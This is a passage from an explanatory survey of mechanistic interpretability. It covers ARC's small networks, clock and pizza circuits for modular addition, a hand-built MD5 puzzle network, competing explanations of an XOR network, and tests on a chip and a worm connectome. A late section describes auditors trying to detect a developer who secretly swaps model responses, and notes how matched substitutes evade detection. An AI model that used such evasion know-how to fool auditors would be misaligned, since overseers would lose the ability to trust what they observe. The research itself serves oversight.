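ARC uses a second measure, surprise accounting, to decide whether an explanation is complete. One bit of surprise is a yes-or-no check that had an even chance of going either way. The explanation above uses the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in Wₕ is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, which comes to 14 bits. Checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four safe wedges adds 4. The near-equality in the other two wedges adds 11 bits each, or 22, because two numbers agree to one part in 2¹¹ by chance only about once in 2¹¹ tries. The total is 40 bits. The network's accuracy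 adds almost nothing, because the explanation predicts it nearly exactly.

ARC defines a reading as complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. That number is hard to pin down, but ARC thinks it plausibly matches 40 here, since training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal to get the error rate so low. The rule excludes explanations that only list what the network does in every region. Six wedges are few enough to check one by one, but in a network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers, each neuron can be active or inactive at each number. That makes 160 on-or-off states, so the network could have up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, patterns of activity. A list that long would contain far more bits than the weights.

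### Where the reading stops

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Complete, "more-or-less" |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) | Partial |

For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. Estimating the network's accuracy this way is roughly as efficient as testing it on random lists. ARC thinks it understands this network more or less fully, but is less sure than it is about the smallest one.

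In the network with 432 weights, ARC decoded neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the 16. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that receives almost no input from the others. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the previous values of both neurons, and neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the list begins 3, 5, 4, neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 3 after the first number. They hold 3 and 2 after the second, and 5 and 0 after the third. Neuron 2 therefore stores the largest number before the current one, and neuron 4 stores how much the current number raised the maximum.

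Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the current one, which is 5 − 4 = 1 at this point. Neuron 6 holds the same gap with the previous number, 5, left out. The largest number is then 4, so neuron 6 holds 0. Neuron 1 holds the gap with the number two places back left out. These gaps are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build its 22-neuron network, which computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn.

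Most of the remaining 11 neurons are more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network. All the descriptions of neurons are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors build up, so it cannot derive the 95.3 per cent figure from the weights.

Testing is currently a better way to find this network's accuracy than reading its weights. Running 10,000 random lists gives an estimate with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC would call matching that kind of sampling from the weights, with the same amount of computation, a major research breakthrough. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the weights determine the accuracy even though nobody has an efficient way to extract it from them without running the network.

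Some readers of the post took up the challenge. One fitted a formula to the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance, but the reader could only partly explain how the weights produced it. Another, Martin Keane, found that the network's accuracy rises to 100 per cent if every number except the two largest is set to zero. Keane also worked out which neurons are active at each step, which turns the rest of the calculation into ordinary linear algebra. A commenter also asked for an accuracy estimate derived from the weights rather than from observed correlations. Keane reported getting close, but was unsure whether the analysis met the terms of the challenge.

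The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later results concern untrained networks with random weights. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. It relies on activations being close to normally distributed, and training can change that. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announced at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, also for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that existing methods fail as depth grows and that trained networks are "remarkably hard". Hilton (2025) reported in *Low probability estimation* that,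 for small trained transformers of one to four layers, refined black-box methods were better than white-box methods at estimating how often rare outputs occur.

Researchers have used automatic methods to read some other small recurrent networks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that converts a trained network into a finite-state machine (a list of states and rules for moving between them) and then into Python code. The program succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks.

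### Addition on a clock face

Whether researchers can read a network depends on more than its size. The best-known successful reading is of a transformer with more than 220,000 weights, about five hundred times as many as the recurrent network that ARC failed to read. The transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

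In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network quickly memorised the training pairs but did poorly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The network's answers alone do not show what method had replaced memorisation.

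Nanda and colleagues found that it represents each number as an angle. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 3 becomes 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network does not store the angles directly. For a number a and a frequency w, it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), and then combines the values for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

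cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct sum. On the twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 is one o'clock, which scores 1. Twelve o'clock and two o'clock each score 0.87, and seven o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a wrong answer one step away would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network separates them by adding up the scores from five frequencies, which go around the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times in 113 steps. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer next to it scores about −1.97, because at most of these frequencies a single step goes a long way around the circle.

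The weights, the activations and interventions all support this reading. The embedding table (the vectors that represent each number) has significant components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those. The combined weights from the MLP to the logits match the sines and cosines of these five frequencies with an error below 0.55 per cent. Removing the five frequencies reduces performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improves it. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with those from the formula, the network's loss (its average penalty for putting probability on wrong answers) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

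Nanda and colleagues also found that the network was already forming its method during training while it still failed on unseen pairs. They measured how well it did with only the five frequencies, and with everything except them. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, which happened later, when training removed what the network had memorised. Tracking only accuracy on unseen pairs would have missed most of this development.

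Reading a network can depend on choosing the right mathematical description. Earlier researchers found every frequency present in networks trained on modular multiplication, with no obvious pattern, and concluded that these networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent disorder to the wrong choice of transform. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Analysis in terms of these exponents again finds a small number of frequencies. A failed attempt to read a network is therefore weak evidence that it has no readable method.

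### Clock and Pizza

Other networks learn modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned Nanda's method, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, which always mixes the two inputs in fixed proportions, and learned a method they call the Pizza.

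Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the sines and cosines of one input by those of the other. The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two inputs, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding a slice of pizza. This needs an absolute value rather than a multiplication, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

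On the twelve-hour clock, 10 and 3 have a midpoint in the direction of 15 degrees, at 0.26 of the distance from the centre to the edge. Doubling the direction gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The numbers 7 and 6 also add up to 1, but they are neighbours, and their midpoint is close to the edge. It lies at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390 and again gives one o'clock. The formulas for the two methods' scores are:

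Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

| Sum | Clock's score for the correct answer | Pizza's score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the Pizza's weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method cannot tell them apart. Real networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent. The Clock network reached 100 per cent with three.

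The logits of two accurate networks can show which is the Clock and which the Pizza, but their final answers cannot. In a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, the logit for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measure from 0 to 1, on which low values indicate a Pizza. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. After they isolated a single circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. An observer may therefore need no internal access beyond the logits to distinguish two known methods, even in networks that always agree, but the researchers used internals as well as logits to discover the Pizza method.

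Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two methods as they varied the network's width or attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract algorithm behind such variants, so the number of methods depends partly on how abstractly they are described.

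### Turning a reading into a guarantee

Nanda and colleagues explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits, but that figure is an average, and guaranteeing that the network is right requires a limit on the largest error. On the twelve-hour clock with one frequency, the Clock formula gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and the next-best answer 0.87. Suppose someone proves that, for a given set of inputs, a real network's logits are never more than 0.06 away from the formula's. The correct answer then has a logit of at least 0.94 and no other answer has more than 0.93, so the network must be right on every input in the set. Its accuracy is therefore at least the proportion of all inputs that are in the set.

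Running the network on all 12,769 pairs also proves its accuracy modulo 113, and takes almost no time. A proof based on the mechanism is more valuable when there are too many inputs to test. The two-neuron network accepts any pair of real numbers, so testing can't cover them all, but ARC's argument about the four safe wedges does. For larger networks, the worst-case errors of successive steps can add up until the guarantee is useless. Some researchers therefore settle for an estimate, which may be wrong. For example, Wu (2024) tries to estimate the average probability that a small model gives to the correct answer when finding the largest of several whole numbers (*max of k Heuristic Estimator*).

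Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose a standard between a good average fit and a proof. They treat an interpretation as a program with the same sequence of steps as the network, together with a translation between the program's symbols and the network's activations. The standard has four conditions, each of which must hold on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

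- After every step, the program run from the start must agree with the network.
- Each step, given the network's own state as input, must produce the same result as the network's version.
- Replacing the first part of the network with the first part of the program must leave the final answer unchanged.
- Replacing any single step must also leave the answer unchanged.

Researchers can test all four conditions on a sample of inputs and calculate a confidence interval for ε. Palumbo and colleagues think Nanda's evidence resembles tests of the second and fourth conditions, which examine steps one at a time. They found no equivalent of the other two, which check whether small errors accumulate across steps. For instance, if each of three steps is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the whole account could be wrong on 3 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues applied the standard to a two-layer transformer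 that judges with 99.76 per cent accuracy whether simple logical formulas can be true. In their interpretation, the first layer identifies the clauses and the second tests different assignments of true and false to the variables.

These tests matter because a network may contain every intermediate result of a textbook method without using the method. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to pick out one digit of a number N written in base B. For example, the last digit of 255 in base 16 is 15. The textbook method raises B to the power of the digit's position D, divides N by the result, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by B. The models were right 99.83 per cent of the time on combinations of number and base absent from the training data. Probes predicted the power and the quotient very accurately from the activations at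 the token for D.

Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that passes from this token to the output positions with information from another prompt. If the two prompts had different numbers or different bases, the answer never changed. If they differed in D, the models gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. So although the activations at the token contained a quotient that depended on N, B and D, the output positions used only D from that route. A search for the connections that mattered found mostly separate paths for the three inputs, which met at the output. Darade and Thorat did not fully work out how the network combines the inputs there, so the reading is incomplete.

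### A puzzle network built by hand

An outsider's reading of a network can be checked when its designers know exactly what it computes. The trading firm Jane Street published such a network as a puzzle, with all its weights and a single example in which the input "vegetable dog" gives the output 0. The firm's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student named Alex solved it.

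The outputs showed almost nothing, because the network returns 0 for nearly every input. Someone who could only query it would have little reason to think that it did anything else. The weights were more helpful from the start. All of them were whole numbers, so somebody had designed the network rather than trained it. The last two layers compared sixteen numbers, each one byte long, with sixteen fixed values. For a number v and a fixed value x, they computed:

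ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If x is 5, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 when v is 5, 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 when v is 6, and 0 when v is 4. A constant of −15 in the final layer meant the output could be 1 only if all sixteen comparisons succeeded. Alex could see the fixed values in the weights, so he knew what the earlier layers had to produce, but not which input would make them produce it.

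Alex first tried to solve the network as a system of equations. He merged neurons that only copied values, which reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. Further simplification also failed. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times and asked ChatGPT which common functions use 32 blocks of computation. The answer suggested a hash function, which scrambles a message into a short code and is designed to be very hard to reverse. He computed several standard hashes of test inputs and compared them with the activations in the second-to-last layer. The activations matched MD5, a hash function from the 1990s.

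The network's output matched MD5 only for inputs of 32 characters or fewer. Alex matched the network's neurons to the variables in the algorithm and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of longer messages incorrectly. Jane Street, which designed the network, had not known about this bug, and testing only short inputs would not have exposed it.

Alex understood the network but still could not calculate the input that produced a 1, because MD5 is hard to reverse even for someone who knows every step. He found the input only by guessing, helped by hints that it was two lowercase English words separated by a space. His first list of 10,000 words was too short, but a longer one contained the answer. As with the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, a rare input that is hard to find triggers a different output. Here, however, anyone who reads the weights can see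 the final comparison and tell that such an input may exist.

### Networks trained to be readable

The networks described so far do one narrow task each. OpenAI has tried to make language models easier to read by changing how it trains them. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but trained so that the great majority of their weights are zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few dozen connections.

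To test whether this helped, OpenAI chose simple tasks by hand. For each one, it removed as much of the model as it could while preserving performance, and examined what was left. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this uses five channels of the residual stream, two MLP neurons in the first layer, and two attention channels in a later one. The MLP neurons detect that there is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. The attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

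The circuit still works if everything else in the model is removed, and the model fails at the task if the circuit's few connections are deleted. This is strong evidence that the model uses these connections to close strings. But the circuit fully explains only one behaviour. OpenAI has only partial explanations for even slightly harder behaviours, such as tracking a variable's type, and says that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

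Setting more weights to zero also makes a model of a given size worse at predicting text, though its circuits become simpler. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret than smaller ones, but sparse models are inefficient to train and run, and those OpenAI has studied are far smaller than its leading systems. OpenAI suggests either extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or finding more efficient ways to train sparse ones.

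Nick Cammarata doubts that ordinary models are so tangled. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Understanding individual neurons is a different standard from ARC's. ARC could say what five neurons in its 432-weight network computed, but still could not derive how often the network would be wrong.

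## Systems whose parts are all known but whose explanation is still disputed

An explanation of a network is a short account of how its neurons together produce an answer, such as the clock method for modular addition. Researchers studying the same weights can propose different explanations, and the usual tests may not show which is right. Similar problems arise with a computer chip and a worm's nervous system.

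### 45,543 explanations from one search

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler logical steps, including these two:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then used two kinds of search to look for every explanation of the network that would pass the field's usual tests.

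The first search started from circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections. The researchers deleted everything outside a circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits that did. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values always fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

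The second search started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. When the first formula above receives the inputs 1 and 1, its OR and AND steps both give 1, so it returns 0. Replacing the AND value with 0, its value for inputs 1 and 0, makes the formula return 1. If the network uses this formula, copying the corresponding activations from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) should also change its output to 1. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap. The researchers tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match their steps to parts of the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

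Most of these explanations conflict because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search.

The task's simplicity probably explains some of this. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding more than four functions did not noticeably reduce it further. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone. The researchers could not search its earlier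 layers.

Researchers agree on what the individual neurons in these networks compute, but not on which simpler algorithm, if any, best describes the networks. The tests of proposed algorithms are also less strict than the Alignment Research Center's standard for AlgZoo, which requires an explanation to account for the network's error rate.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

A step in an algorithm rarely corresponds to a single neuron in a larger network. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new variables and can convert them back. They swap the value of one variable between runs and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. They usually allow only linear maps, which in practice rotate or reflect the space of activations.

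Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task. The proof relies on assumptions that the researchers consider reasonable for most real networks. It must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for texts. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and must be able to produce every possible output. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to fit the algorithm's steps.

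The result holds because a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. If a layer's activations identify the input, the map can recover the input, compute whatever value the algorithm needs at that step, and output it as one of the new variables. After a swap, it can convert the variables back into activations that make the network give the predicted answer. With such a map, a perfect match is not evidence about the network's own method.

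Sutter and colleagues also matched an algorithm to networks that could not do the task. They gave Pythia language models sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describe one giving something to the other. If Kristi is the giver, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a complex map, the algorithm matched models with random weights on 100 per cent of swaps. It also matched the two smallest trained models, though less closely, and neither of them had learned the task.

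Linear maps make the test informative again. In a model with 410 million weights, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Using them assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the network stores each variable along its own directions in the space of activations. There is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, so a linear map could miss a variable that the network uses. A more complex map could create a variable that the network does not use, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two kinds of map.

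### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to depend on the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of regions they examined. If a scan covers 10,000 small regions and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking active by accident, about 500 will look active even if none are.

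*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, but researchers have produced plausible explanations of them using probes, circuit searches and several other methods. The correction missing from the salmon study removes only the simplest cases. In the harder ones, the result from a trained network is well above chance, but an untrained network gives much the same result.

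The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and calculate a p-value, which is small if random copies rarely do as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

If 3 out of 100 copies score at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does.

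The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to tell from its activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. In every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of the model. In a test on parts of speech, only probes trained on the middle layers beat those trained on the copies.

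Probes succeed on random networks because the input contains much of the information. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. Comparing a model with random copies of it separates this information from what the model adds. In a small Pythia model, for example, the vectors for the words in place names accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers accounted for significantly more than the random ones.

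Beating a random network is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. It does not show that the model uses the information, and it would not help anyone choose among the XOR network's explanations. The paper therefore also proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would specify which questions about the network it has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

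L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. The questions can include what would happen if someone changed a particular activation. If several explanations have the same lowest error, researchers should report all of them. This does not settle which is right, but it stops a method from presenting one of many as the only answer.

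### Neuroscience methods on a games chip

Random networks show whether a method finds structure where there is none. A computer chip allows the opposite test, because engineers know its exact structure. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

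Computer science students learn that such a chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit adds numbers using circuits made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to a description like this.

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
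|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped all three games, 1,565 had no effect, and some stopped only one game | Transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, not to games |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
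| Average the activity in each region | Regions had rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect them | The influence runs both ways |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some components followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but say little about how the chip processes information |

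The removal experiment correctly showed that some transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. A researcher could easily misread this as evidence that they are specialised for Donkey Kong, when they may belong to an adder that the other games happen not to need at start-up. The finding would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. Researchers who train a small network on one task already have this advantage. Those who study a language model have to find prompts that isolate one operation, and may not know whether they have succeeded.

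An excellent explanation of the chip exists, but these methods did not lead to it in the experiment, even with complete and noiseless data. Jonas and Kording used mostly classic techniques and caution against generalising from chips to brains. But they argue that most of the differences between the two should have made the chip easier to analyse, because it is deterministic, much smaller than a brain, and built from only one type of transistor.

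### What a worm's wiring diagram predicts

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 biologists published a map of the connections between them, called a connectome. Many scientists hoped it would show how signals flow through the animal. But according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, models built from the map bore little resemblance to the activity researchers later measured in living worms.

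Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the flow of signals directly. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

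Neurons with a direct connection in the connectome were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some strong responses occurred where the wiring suggested almost none. Randi and colleagues simulated the responses, using the connectome for the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate whether it excites or inhibits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the measurements and 0 is no better than predicting the average response every time, the simulation scored below 0. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the measurements helped, but agreement remained poor.

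Chemical signals that travel outside the wiring explain part of the gap between the simulation's predictions and the measured responses. The neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. These responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms with a defect in releasing certain signalling molecules. Randi and colleagues found 53 other pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. Their worms were immobilised and had genetic modifications that made them less active than normal, so some signals may differ in ordinary worms.

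The two maps also differ in their large-scale organisation. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) sorted the 188 neurons of the head into 20 groups by wiring and six by measured signals. The overlap between the two groupings scored only 0.105, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, were one clear exception. They have only two connections to the rest of the network and formed a separate group in both maps. The most highly connected neurons also differed between the maps, except for one pair involved in moving backwards.

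A later model was much more successful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a simulation in which one neuron can directly affect another only if the connectome connects them. The researchers fitted the strengths of these connections to recordings of worms under stimulation, then tested the model on other worms. It predicted the responses of individual neurons 92 per cent as well as those responses could be reproduced. Models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions did much worse, and adding connections absent from the connectome did not help.

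The wiring therefore matters a great deal, but is not enough without measurements of activity. In artificial-network terms, a connectome shows which weights are nonzero and roughly how large they are, but often not their sign. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, point out the same limitation in the fruit fly, whose connectome shows the paths between neurons but not how strongly one affects another. They propose measuring these effects by stimulating neurons. The worm therefore differs from the chip and the XOR network, where researchers had everything that determines what the system does next.

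The signal measurements record only how one neuron responds to another, not what happens between them. Randi and colleagues nevertheless found that they predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the simulation based on the connectome did. This is also a reason not to assume that structure is always more informative than behaviour.

### What interventions and new data can rule out

Defenders of mechanistic explanations can reply that a false explanation should eventually make a false prediction, especially when researchers intervene on the system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which this works. An input X, which is 0 or 1, is copied to two units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone can produce the right output, so three explanations fit the system's normal behaviour: it uses A, it uses B, or it uses both. Preferring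 the simplest explanation doesn't decide between A and B, but forcing one unit to 1 while the input is 0 does.

| | Output when X = 0 | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It uses A" predicts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "It uses B" predicts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "It uses both" predicts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Real system | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the third explanation remains. If at least one candidate fits perfectly, more interventions can only reduce the number that do. But the example is easy because its designers knew which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup route may be active only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance where to look for it. All 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed every interchange intervention that Méloux and colleagues applied.

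Testing predictions on new data rules out other errors. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex alignment map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names because it had learned details of its training examples. Predictions for new worms ruled out the shuffled wiring diagrams. Neither test is foolproof, because some of Sutter's complex maps worked on new examples of the kind they had trained on, even in random networks.

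Accurate predictions can also leave the route of a signal uncertain. The worm model has no chemical signals outside the wiring, so it explains responses between unconnected neurons as signals passing through other neurons. For some of those pairs, the experiments on mutants suggest that the signal is chemical and travels outside the wiring. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter that such signals may be very important for an individual connection even if they account for little of the total.

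Whether the dispute matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network in familiar conditions might likewise accept any explanation that works. The choice matters more for untested inputs, where explanations that agree on all the available data can still disagree.

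## Experiments that compare outputs and internals on the same model

Researchers can test the shortfall claim without fully explaining a network. They choose a known fact about a model, give one observer only the outputs and another both the outputs and the internals, and compare how accurately each recovers the fact.

### Opening small classifiers one layer at a time

In the most systematic test of this kind, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. At the lowest level of access, an auditor receives only the audited model's prediction. The next level adds the logit, and further levels add the hidden layers one by one, starting nearest the output. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the auditor, and ran every combination 64 times.

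Two of the three tasks use classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer. Each classifier has five inputs, hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and 808 weights. Each was trained on its own artificial dataset.

One task is to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If the average is 0.60 for one group and 0.45 for the other, the gap is 0.15. Of 1,650 classifiers, Goyal and colleagues used 1,155 to train the auditors and 253 to test them. Access to the logit and hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making the auditor larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditor had at least 10,000 parameters (weights and biases). With 100 queries, a large auditor could estimate the gap accurately from the predictions alone. The gap is calculated from outputs, so enough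 outputs will always reveal it.

In the other task, an auditor tries to catch a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a query to one of 1,500 classifiers, and the developer sometimes returns the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the auditor finds a randomly chosen manipulated response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

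AUROC stayed at about 0.50 when the auditor had only predictions, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the logit added 0.08 to AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it plausibly keeps details that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but a larger auditor rarely helped.

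The score of 0.50 applies when the auditor judges a single answer from a classifier it did not encounter in training. Either answer would be plausible for some classifier. How much the hidden layers help also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs whose logits were about as far from zero as those of the real inputs. When they skipped this step, the substitutes had logits close to zero, and the auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the logit alone.

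### Four language models instructed to lie

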